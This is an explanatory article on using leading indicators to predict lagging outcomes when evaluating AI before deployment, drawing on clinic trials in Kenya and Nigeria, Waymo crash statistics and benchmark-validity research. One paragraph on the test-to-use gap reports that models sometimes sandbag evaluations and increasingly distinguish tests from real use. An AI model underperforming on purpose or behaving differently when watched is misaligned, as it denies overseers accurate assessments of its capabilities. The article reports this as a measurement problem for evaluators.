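# Leading indicators and lagging outcomes in evaluating AI systems before high-stakes deployment

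## What leading indicators and lagging outcomes are

In AI evaluation, a leading indicator is something an evaluator can measure before a system goes into use, or early in its use, to predict a later result. That result, such as a death, a crash or a missed cancer, is the lagging outcome. The people who approve AI systems for hospitals, roads or general release care about outcomes, but they mostly have to base their decisions on indicators because the outcomes occur afterward.

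One such decision is whether a network of clinics should switch on an AI assistant that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. When a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text). The model returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow rings a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

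### What the clinics could measure

The easiest measure is the model's score on a medical exam or another benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), which requires no patients. The network could also ask its staff to grade the model's advice on real cases, as Penda did with an earlier version of the assistant. Penda's quality team graded 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding), gave 64 of them a 5 and 21 a 4, and found no unsafe advice. A third measure is whether clinicians act on the advice. At Penda, they had to click a button to get it and did so in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers found many cases where a clinician had ignored correct advice.

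Independent physicians can also assess the work itself by reading the notes and counting errors, as they did when Korom and colleagues studied the newer version across 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But a reviewer sees only the record, and a clinician can write a fuller note without giving better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) went beyond the record in two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, and judged the health workers' care plans without knowing which ones had AI help. The researchers also compared the plans with laboratory tests for common conditions.

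Patient outcomes come last. In Penda's routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A network could also count hospital admissions, deaths, or treatment failures within 14 days, the last of which is the main outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

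| Measurement | When the network can have it | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Exam or benchmark score | Before installing anything | Intermediate capability |
| Staff grades for the model's advice | Before use or in a small pilot | Intermediate capability |
| How often clinicians act on the advice | First weeks of use | Process measure |
| Errors in the notes | Weeks to months | Process measure |
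| Treatment failure within 14 days | Months, to gather enough patients | Outcome |
| Hospital admission or death | Longest, because both are rare | Outcome |

An intermediate capability is an ability that the system or its user needs for a good outcome, such as spotting a wrong prescription. A process measure describes how people do the work, which lies between capability and outcome. Either becomes a leading indicator when someone uses it to predict patient outcomes.

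Whether a measure is a leading indicator or a lagging outcome depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads breast X-rays. The number of cancers that doctors find at screening lags the software's accuracy, since nobody can count them until the software is running. The same number leads deaths from breast cancer, which take years to show. A radiologist might reasonably call the cancers found an outcome, while a health ministry would call them an indicator, and an imperfect one, because some of those cancers would never have killed the patient. AI developers apply the term "leading indicator" at an even earlier stage. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, uses it for early warnings of emerging capabilities, but for anyone worried about attacks, a capability is itself only an indicator that an attack could happen.

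### Where the terms come from

The terms began in economics. In *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, Moore (1983) recounts how in 1937, as the American economy slid back into recession, the Treasury Secretary asked the National Bureau of Economic Research for a list of statistics that would best show when the recession would end. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced the list in six weeks, and it was published in May 1938. The recovery began in June, and its first signs appeared in their leading indicators.

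Moore did not think one success was enough. An indicator has to be tested on data that its designers never used, preferably data that did not yet exist when they chose it. Moore therefore checked a list he had drawn up in 1950, from records ending in 1938, against the business cycles of 1948 to 1975. The leading series turned before the economy in 89% of comparisons at peaks, up from 80% in the older records, and in 71% at troughs, down from 81%. Few AI indicators have been tested this rigorously on new data.

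Industrial safety adopted the same two terms. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warned chemical plants that finding a weakness through a major incident is "too late and too costly". It advised them to set a leading and a lagging indicator for each important safeguard. The leading indicator uses routine checks that people carry out key activities as intended, and the lagging indicator shows when the safeguard has failed. RAND, an American research organisation, later applied both terms to automated vehicles, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018). *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI. It argues that evaluators can measure real-world performance without waiting for harm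 and that early detection makes the remedy cheaper, but that someone must keep watching after release for harms that nobody foresaw during testing.

Hopkins (2009) criticizes the distinction in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, finding that the British guide applies it inconsistently. If an alarm fails during a routine test, the failure is a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, because a routine check revealed it. But it is a lagging one under the guide's contrast between inputs and outcomes, because the safeguard was already broken. Hopkins thinks the label matters much less than whether the event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate. An industry can track its death rate from year to year, but a single plant that goes years without a death can't judge its safety that way and has to count something more frequent, such as leaks. Similarly, a national health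 service may see enough deaths to judge an AI assistant by them, but a network of 16 clinics probably won't.

In medicine, a leading indicator that a clinical trial uses in place of the result patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) describes that result as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Blood pressure, the example in the HTA Glossary's *surrogate endpoint* entry, is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks. Patients generally can't feel their blood pressure, but trials can measure it in weeks. American regulators classify surrogates by the strength of the evidence behind them, as candidate, reasonably likely or validated, and statisticians have formal criteria for validation. AI evaluation has no equivalent classification in general use.

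### Predictive validity and construct validity

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts a later result that someone measured separately. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure, where a construct is something that no one can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a modest claim and easy to check. Concluding from the same score that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert would need far more evidence. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test.

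Injury rates at two industrial sites show that a measure can have construct validity but almost no predictive validity. The Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia had an excellent record on injuries that cost workers time off, and BP also tracked such injuries at its Texas City refinery. The injury rate is a sound measure of how well a company protects workers from falls, electrocution and vehicle accidents, so it has construct validity for personal safety. But it had almost no predictive validity for the explosions that later struck both sites because, as Hopkins explains, most injuries come from everyday hazards that have little to do with the escape of gas or flammable liquid. Hopkins adds that nobody in aviation would judge the safety of an airline's flights by its staff injury rate. Leaks and other releases would have been a better indicator at Texas City, which had recorded several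 hundred of them in the year before the explosion.

An indicator can also predict an outcome without anyone knowing why. Moore's economic series kept predicting turning points even though economists had no agreed theory of the business cycle and could not explain many of the sequences. But Moore could not tell in advance which patterns would last. An evaluator who knows why a score predicts an outcome has at least some basis for judging whether it will still do so in a different clinic or with a new model.

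A third property, incremental validity, is how much a new measure improves prediction when added to existing measures. If Penda's audit of 100 cases already predicts errors in the notes, an exam score that predicts them equally well may add nothing.

### A few statistical terms

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the assistants with higher exam scores also tend to prevent more errors, the correlation is positive. This does not prove that raising an assistant's exam score would make it prevent more errors.

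Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a test catches, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it doesn't flag. Suppose 50 notes in 1,000 contain a serious error and the assistant has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 45 of the errors but also raises 95 false alarms, so about two alerts in three are wrong. Penda had this problem in testing, where red alerts fired too often for missing details of a patient's history. Clinicians who see too many alerts may begin to ignore them, so the team relaxed that threshold and kept the strict one for missing vital signs.

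An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. At Penda, 3.8% of patients in the group with the assistant were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.88. A value below 1 means the event was less common with the assistant.

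A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Agweyu and colleagues report an interval of 0.55 to 1.08 for the odds ratio of treatment failure, which is compatible with both a large benefit and slight harm.

A randomized trial assigns the tool by chance. If clinicians chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might adopt it first, and they might have made fewer errors even without it. Researchers often randomize clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who learns something from the tool while treating one patient still knows it when treating another who was assigned to care without it.

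### The gap between tests and use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in AI testing: performance on tests before deployment "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". The report is the broadest recent review of the question, drawing on more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations.

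One problem with benchmarks is construct validity, since a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut or may remember the question from its training data. Predictive validity is weak too. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. The review also cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The experiment is stronger evidence than the medical study, because some systems with good scores will sometimes fail even if the benchmark is useful, whereas the experiment showed the error rate rising with little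 change in the score.

A model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well people do with its help. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. This is a reason to be cautious about Penda's staff survey, in which every respondent who had the assistant said it improved the quality of their care.

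Test scores can also understate what a model can do. Models sometimes perform below their ability during a test, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. A falsely low score is the greater danger for someone checking whether a model could help build a weapon, whereas a clinic network should mostly worry about a falsely high one.

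The evidence in the review dates from before December 2025, and newer models score higher. Higher scores alone don't show that the gap has closed, because the gap concerns how well scores reflect performance in real use. Benchmarks still have some value, since a new training method that raises scores on several of them tends to help on new real-world tasks too, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. People are already making high-stakes decisions on questionable readings of benchmark results, according to a warning to policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*.

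Before it switches the assistant on, the clinic network needs to work out what to measure, whether that measurement predicts what happens to patients, and, if it does, how far to trust the prediction when a mistake would harm them.

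## Naming the outcome and calculating what it takes to observe it

Before choosing an indicator, an evaluator has to write down the outcome it should predict, the population in which to count that outcome, the time window, and how large a harm would change the decision. From these, the evaluator can calculate how many patients or miles it would take to observe the outcome directly. Sometimes the number is small enough that the evaluator can do so and doesn't need an indicator.

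### What to write down

The trial at Penda's clinics is a good model. Agweyu and colleagues counted a treatment failure when, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two family physicians judged each reported case without knowing whether the clinician had the assistant. The trial included people who came to one of 16 clinics with a health problem, but excluded planned visits, such as vaccinations, and anyone who needed emergency stabilization. The researchers designed it to detect a drop in failures from 2% of patients to 1%.

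Each of these choices limits what anyone can conclude. Excluding emergencies leaves out the patients whom a wrong suggestion could hurt fastest. A broad definition of failure gives researchers more events to count (196 failures, compared with 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), but most of them are fairly mild, so a tool could prevent many return visits without preventing any deaths.

How much harm to tolerate is a value judgement, and it is better to make it before the data arrive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of AI for breast screening. The trial would count the AI-supported method as no worse only if the results ruled out a 20% rise in interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last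 one. A health ministry willing to tolerate only a 5% rise would need a trial more than ten times as large, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of women needed.

Even death is hard to define as an outcome. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a driverless Waymo taxi in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo compares itself with human drivers by counting crashes that involve contact with its vehicle, whoever was at fault, and grading each by the worst injury to anyone involved. The Dallas death would count under that rule, but probably not if the outcome were deaths that the software caused. The company also groups deaths with serious injuries, because if it counted serious injuries alone, a system that turned injuries into deaths would look safer.

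Whether a self-driving car appears safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars drive, and 1.95 in Phoenix. A self-driving car with a rate of 3 would therefore appear safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix. The choice of which miles to count also matters. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, and including those miles can lower the injury rate because there is nobody inside the car to be hurt.

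### What a clean record shows

Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in 100 cases, which sounds reassuring. To see how reassuring it is, suppose the true chance of unsafe advice is p per case. The chance that N cases in a row all turn out safe is then (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

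p ≈ 3/N

An evaluator who sees zero events in N trials can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3 in N. For Penda's 100 cases, the limit is 3%. At that rate, the assistant would give unsafe advice nearly 1,200 times over the 39,849 visits in the later study, so the audit alone could not rule out a serious problem.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Setting 3/N equal to that rate gives an N of about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

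The requirement is far lower for more common events, and far higher for anyone who wants a precise rate or proof of an improvement:

| What the evaluator wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
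| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At 50 million miles a quarter, the pace reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), it would have passed 275 million about a week later. Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million in late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

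Passing 275 million miles doesn't settle whether the cars match human drivers on deaths, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to test for a difference. The 275 million figure holds only if nobody has died. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the requirement to roughly 435 million miles, so the requirement depends on whether the Dallas crash counts.

The test would also fail most fleets that are twice as safe as human drivers. Human drivers would be involved in about three deaths, on average, over 275 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5, which leaves it only a 22% chance of covering that distance with no deaths.

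Reading the mileage as proof has two further problems. First, Kalra and Paddock's death rate is from 2013 and covers every vehicle on every American road, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo's published comparisons cover surface streets in a few cities with little snow. Second, the miles were driven by many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because splitting them up would leave too little data on each version. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's record so far, but a new release starts with no miles. Crediting it with the old ones assumes that it is at least as safe as its predecessors, which is what a regulator would want to know.

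Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars could not establish safety by test driving before release. They have been right so far, since Waymo collected most of its miles after release, while running a taxi service.

### Comparing two groups

A clinic network has a different problem. Some treatments fail with or without the assistant, so the network has to compare two groups of patients, and the groups will differ a little by chance even if the assistant does nothing. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

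n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the assistant and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference when there isn't one at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose the network wants to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, or one failure prevented for every 200 patients:

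n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

That is 10,800 patients in each group. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take only about 2,300. Smaller effects need much larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. A similar formula gives the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20% improvement in road deaths.

The calculation treats every patient as independent of the others. At Penda they weren't, because Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians. A careful clinician's patients all tend to do a bit better, so a second patient from the same clinician adds less information than a first patient from another. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by a "design effect":

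design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how alike one clinician's patients are, usually from 0 (no more alike than patients of different clinicians) to 1 (identical). The researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. Each group then needs 16,200 patients instead of 10,800, and therefore 180 clinicians.

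The trial had only 103 clinicians, and on these assumptions running it for longer would not have made up the difference. With ρ at 0.0056, each clinician contributes at most as much information as about 180 independent patients (1 divided by ρ), however many people they treat. Fifty clinicians in each group therefore provide the equivalent of at most about 9,000 independent patients per group, short of the 10,800 required. A network of this size would have to bring in other clinics or be limited to detecting a larger effect. Simulations for the trial found that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

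### Delay and model turnover

Observing outcomes also takes time, and the systems change while researchers wait. Gommers and colleagues enrolled their first participants in April 2021 and their last in December 2022. They needed more than 100,000 women because fewer than 2 in 1,000 had an interval cancer, and they had to wait up to two years for those cancers to appear. They published the result in early 2026, almost five years after the trial began.

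Language models are replaced faster than that. Researchers tested several of them as medical advisers to the public in autumn 2024 and reported the results in February 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones in the experiment. Agweyu and colleagues used a May 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o and call their result a "temporal benchmark" because they expect newer versions to reason better and be safer.

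In the Kenyan trial, though, analysis, writing and peer review took longer than observing the outcome. Enrolment took 12 weeks, and the follow-up calls were over by mid-August 2025. The journal received the paper in December and accepted it the following June, nearly ten months after the calls ended. A clinic network deciding about its own software could skip most of that process.

Model turnover is a problem for indicators too. A team can quickly rerun a benchmark on a new model, but any evidence that the benchmark predicts patient outcomes will have come from older models.

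### How strong the case for indicators is

The practical reasons for using leading indicators are that outcomes are rare and delayed, but there is also an ethical reason. Kalra and Paddock calculate, from (1.96/0.2)², that an evaluator has to observe 96 deaths to estimate a self-driving car's death rate to within 20%. Waiting for 96 people to die would be hard to defend if tests of how the car handles junctions could have shown earlier that it was dangerous.

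Evaluators can look at how automated vehicles drive before anyone is hurt. In 2020, RAND researchers proposed measuring "roadmanship", the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create, in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* (Issues in Science and Technology). The measure might include the time left before a collision. Evaluators could use it in simulation or on a test track, without hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but they would eventually need crash data to learn whether it predicts crashes.

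Human drivers covering the same miles would also kill people, which weakens the ethical argument against waiting for deaths. Waiting is worse only if the cars are more dangerous than the drivers they replace, which is unknown at the start. If the cars are safer, delay would lead to more deaths, and Kalra and Paddock warn that a test that fails to recognise a safer car would needlessly prolong the risks from human drivers. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only marginally safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which holds only if the cars are a little safer, so someone still needs evidence of that before release.

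The case for indicators is strong for road deaths and slow diseases, but much weaker for outcomes that are common and quick. Waymo's fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it covers the 65 million miles needed to show a 20% fall in reported crashes in about four months, and the 161 million needed for injuries in less than ten. Penda's main patient outcome took 14 days to observe. Anyone who claims that outcomes take too long should be able to say which outcome they mean, how many events they need and how many weeks that would take. Without those numbers, the claim may just be an excuse for reporting whatever is easiest to measure.

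### Short randomized deployments

When the outcome is common and appears quickly, evaluators can instead release the system briefly to a random half of its users and compare them with the rest. A clinic network, for example, would switch the assistant on for a random half of its clinicians and count treatment failures in both groups for perhaps 12 weeks before deciding on a full rollout. It needs the control group because failure rates also change with the season, the staff and circulating infections, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate those changes from the software's effect.

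Penda's trial shows that this is feasible. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. Staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, not counting the phone calls and the physicians' time.

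Kalra and Paddock suggest a similar approach for cars, with pilot studies before widespread use, liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. They do not ask for random assignment, which would be harder to arrange on the road. Waymo instead compares its cars' crashes with police records of human crashes, so it has to correct for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police and for differences between neighbourhoods. A company with both driverless and human-driven taxis could avoid much of this correction by assigning trips at random and recording crashes the same way for both.

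Penda's 12-week deployment was enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but a smaller benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed, as could any harm that takes more than 14 days to appear. By the 3/N rule, if a particular kind of catastrophic error never occurred among 9,691 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,200. To guard against errors that rare, the network needs something it can measure in advance.

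## Choosing which intermediate capabilities to measure

Once an evaluator has named the outcome, they can find possible indicators by working backwards from it, asking at each step what has to happen just before. For example, if a clinician at a Penda clinic has chosen the wrong drug, the assistant helps only if the patient recovers on the right one, which requires the clinician to change the prescription. Before that, the assistant has to point out the mistake clearly enough for the clinician to notice and understand it. It can do so only if the notes contain the relevant facts and the model can identify the right drug from them.

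Each link in this chain is a candidate indicator, and each can fail while the others hold. The success rates below are invented.

| Link | What the network could measure | How it might fail on its own | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Score on written cases with complete facts | The model has not learned the local treatment guidelines | 95% |
| The user supplies the facts | Share of notes with everything the model needs | The clinician leaves out an allergy | 80% |
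| The model conveys the answer | Share of correct alerts that clinicians understand | The right advice comes last in a list of ten warnings | 90% |
| The user acts on it | Share of understood alerts that lead to a new prescription | The clinician no longer trusts the alerts | 70% |
| The patient recovers | Recovery within 14 days | The patient can't afford the drug | 90% |

Multiplying the rates gives the share of patients for whom the whole chain holds:

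0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43

So the assistant would correct about 43 of every 100 such mistakes, even though each step works at least 70% of the time. A model that answered every exam question correctly would raise the total only to 45. If clinicians instead acted on 90% of the alerts they understood, the total would rise to 55. At this point the network would learn more from observing how clinicians respond to alerts than from giving the model another exam.

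### What the multiplication assumes

The calculation is exact only if each rate comes from cases in which all the earlier links held. If the network measures each link on a separate set of cases, multiplying the rates assumes that failures at different links are unrelated. They may well be related, since an unusual illness is harder for a model to recognise and for a clinician to describe.

If the failures overlap as much as possible, every step in the chain succeeds for 70% of patients, which is the success rate of the least reliable step. If no patient has more than one failure, the failure rates add up to 75% of patients, and every step succeeds for only 25%. Separate measurements therefore show only that the true figure is between 25% and 70%. To narrow that range, the network has to follow the same cases through the whole chain.

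The multiplication also leaves out other routes to recovery. Some patients get better on the wrong drug, and clinicians catch some of their own mistakes, so the 43% figure does not measure the assistant's benefit. The network can estimate that only with a control group. Changing one rate may also change another. A more sensitive model might recognise more mistakes but lower the response rate by raising more false alarms.

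### A chain with real numbers

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) reconstructs part of the chain from model capability to user outcome, using a trial in which members of the public consulted language models about medical problems. When doctors wrote up each case in a single complete message, the models named the right condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% with messages written by ordinary users, and to 64% in a back-and-forth conversation. After talking to the model, the users themselves named the right condition only 34% of the time.

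Raman and colleagues divide the 61-point loss into two parts. Evaluators can find the first 31 points by testing models on messages collected from real users. The other 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which no set of test questions can measure.

The proportional loss is larger at the user's decision. Moving from doctors' messages to real conversations preserved about two-thirds of the correct answers (64/95), while users' own decisions preserved only about half of those that remained (34/64). These figures come from one trial, and how much of the loss Raman and colleagues assign to users' wording or to conversation depends on which they change first. The chain also ends well before recovery, since a person can name the right condition and still not get treatment.

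Raman and colleagues propose a "BenchmarkCard" to make such gaps visible. A benchmark's designers use this form to state who wrote the questions, whether each contains all the facts, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, who makes the final decision, and what counts as success. A clinic then marks which of these conditions hold in its own setting. None of the five fully held for the benchmark in this trial. No one has yet tested whether the cards lead to better decisions.

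### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

Benchmarks are best at measuring whether a model knows the answer, but even there an average score gives little guidance about new cases. A model that scores 80% on a test could fail mostly on the hard questions or on scattered easy ones, and a clinic needs to know which of its cases resemble the ones the model gets wrong.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question by the abilities it demands and each model on those same abilities. They use these ratings to predict which new questions the model will get right.

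"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" rates test questions on 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The other two record how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and how long it would take a competent person, since longer tasks give more chances to make a mistake. Ratings run from 0 to 5 or more, and each step up should cut the share of people who can answer by roughly a factor of ten. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

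GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its agreement with five human raters scored 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five were authors of the paper, so the test doesn't show that outsiders would read the scales the same way.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions for which no other demand is higher, calculate the share that the model answers correctly at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve:

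P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, k is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for natural science. If k were 1, it would answer about 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions.

Unlike an average score, the ability estimate doesn't change with the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of these science questions correctly. Adding many more level 5 questions would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. However, the estimate depends on the assumption that the curve falls to zero at level 20, far above the level of any real question, and that assumed point gets half the weight in the fit.

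A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale. For their main predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 15 models instead of subtracting demands from abilities. Each classifier was trained on the demands of past questions and whether the model had answered them correctly.

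They judged the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For comparison, they trained a small language model to make the same predictions directly from the text of each question.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings, all 15 models | Trained language model, all 15 models | Demand ratings, GPT-4o only | Demand ratings, OpenAI's o1 only |
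|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The row for new benchmarks is the most relevant to a clinic, whose cases will differ from any existing test. It also has the worst results, especially for o1, which, like most newer models, reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues think the drop comes mainly from a shortage of very hard questions and uneven coverage of the scales, and they expect more varied data to reduce it. Predictions of overall success rates held up better, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks.

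*Nature* published a later version in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Microsoft's summary of that version, *ADeLe*, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 version reports AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for the same models on familiar tasks. If the 88% is an AUROC, it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

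Other researchers derive abilities from the data by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores. In the *ADELE technical blog*, Zhou's team objects that such studies find only one to three abilities, which is hard to reconcile with how uneven models are. But in the team's own results, six scales predicted about as well as the full set, which suggests that prediction doesn't need many scales either. The rest added little incremental validity, although they may still help to explain why a model fails. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small sets of test questions, which makes evaluation cheaper.

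In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), clinicians rated medical image benchmarks on how much reasoning and how much visual skill they require. Questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* required a lot of both, while OmniMedVQA required little of either. Models can solve some other benchmarks from the text alone, so a hospital that wants software to read scans could easily choose a test that hardly involves reading them.

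Zhou and colleagues tested only text questions with a single checkable answer. They left out images, robots and tasks that call for long answers. Few of their questions involved acting over several steps, understanding other minds (about 300 questions) or the harder levels of verbal expression. An assistant needs the last two abilities to draw facts out of a patient and explain its advice. No one in the study acted on a model's answers. The method therefore predicts whether a model will answer correctly, and evaluators need other evidence about how it talks with patients and what patients do with its advice.

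### RAND's tests for a good measure

Evaluators of self-driving cars also have to choose what to measure. In 2017 Uber's self-driving group asked RAND for a way to measure safety that any company could use. The resulting report, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), presents a framework that covers simulation, closed tracks and public roads, from development through a public demonstration to commercial use. Its lagging measures are crashes, injuries, deaths and costs. Its leading measures include traffic violations, disengagements (when a person takes over from the software) and roadmanship (how well the car deals with hazards).

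The framework requires every measure to be valid, feasible, reliable and hard to manipulate. A leading measure is valid if its link to crashes doesn't depend on circumstances. A measure that predicts crashes well at high speed but badly at low speed would mislead anyone who used it to evaluate city taxis.

Disengagements are the most feasible of the three to measure, because California already requires companies testing there to report them. But the count is unreliable because it depends on how cautious the human driver is. A company that wants a good figure can also encourage its drivers to intervene less, which is dangerous when their job is to prevent crashes. A company could instead simulate what would have happened without each intervention and count only the necessary ones. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that the count would then depend on the quality of the simulation, and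 that drivers might start taking over too readily if they knew that unnecessary interventions didn't count.

Making a count of traffic violations more reliable can make it less valid. Human drivers who commit more violations have more crashes later, particularly those who fail to yield or who disobey signals, but the RAND researchers could only assume that this applies to software. They suggest leaving out violations that involve judgement, such as reckless driving, which would make the count more consistent but would also remove some of the behaviour that worries other road users most. A violation can also be the safest action, such as crossing an unbroken line to avoid a collision.

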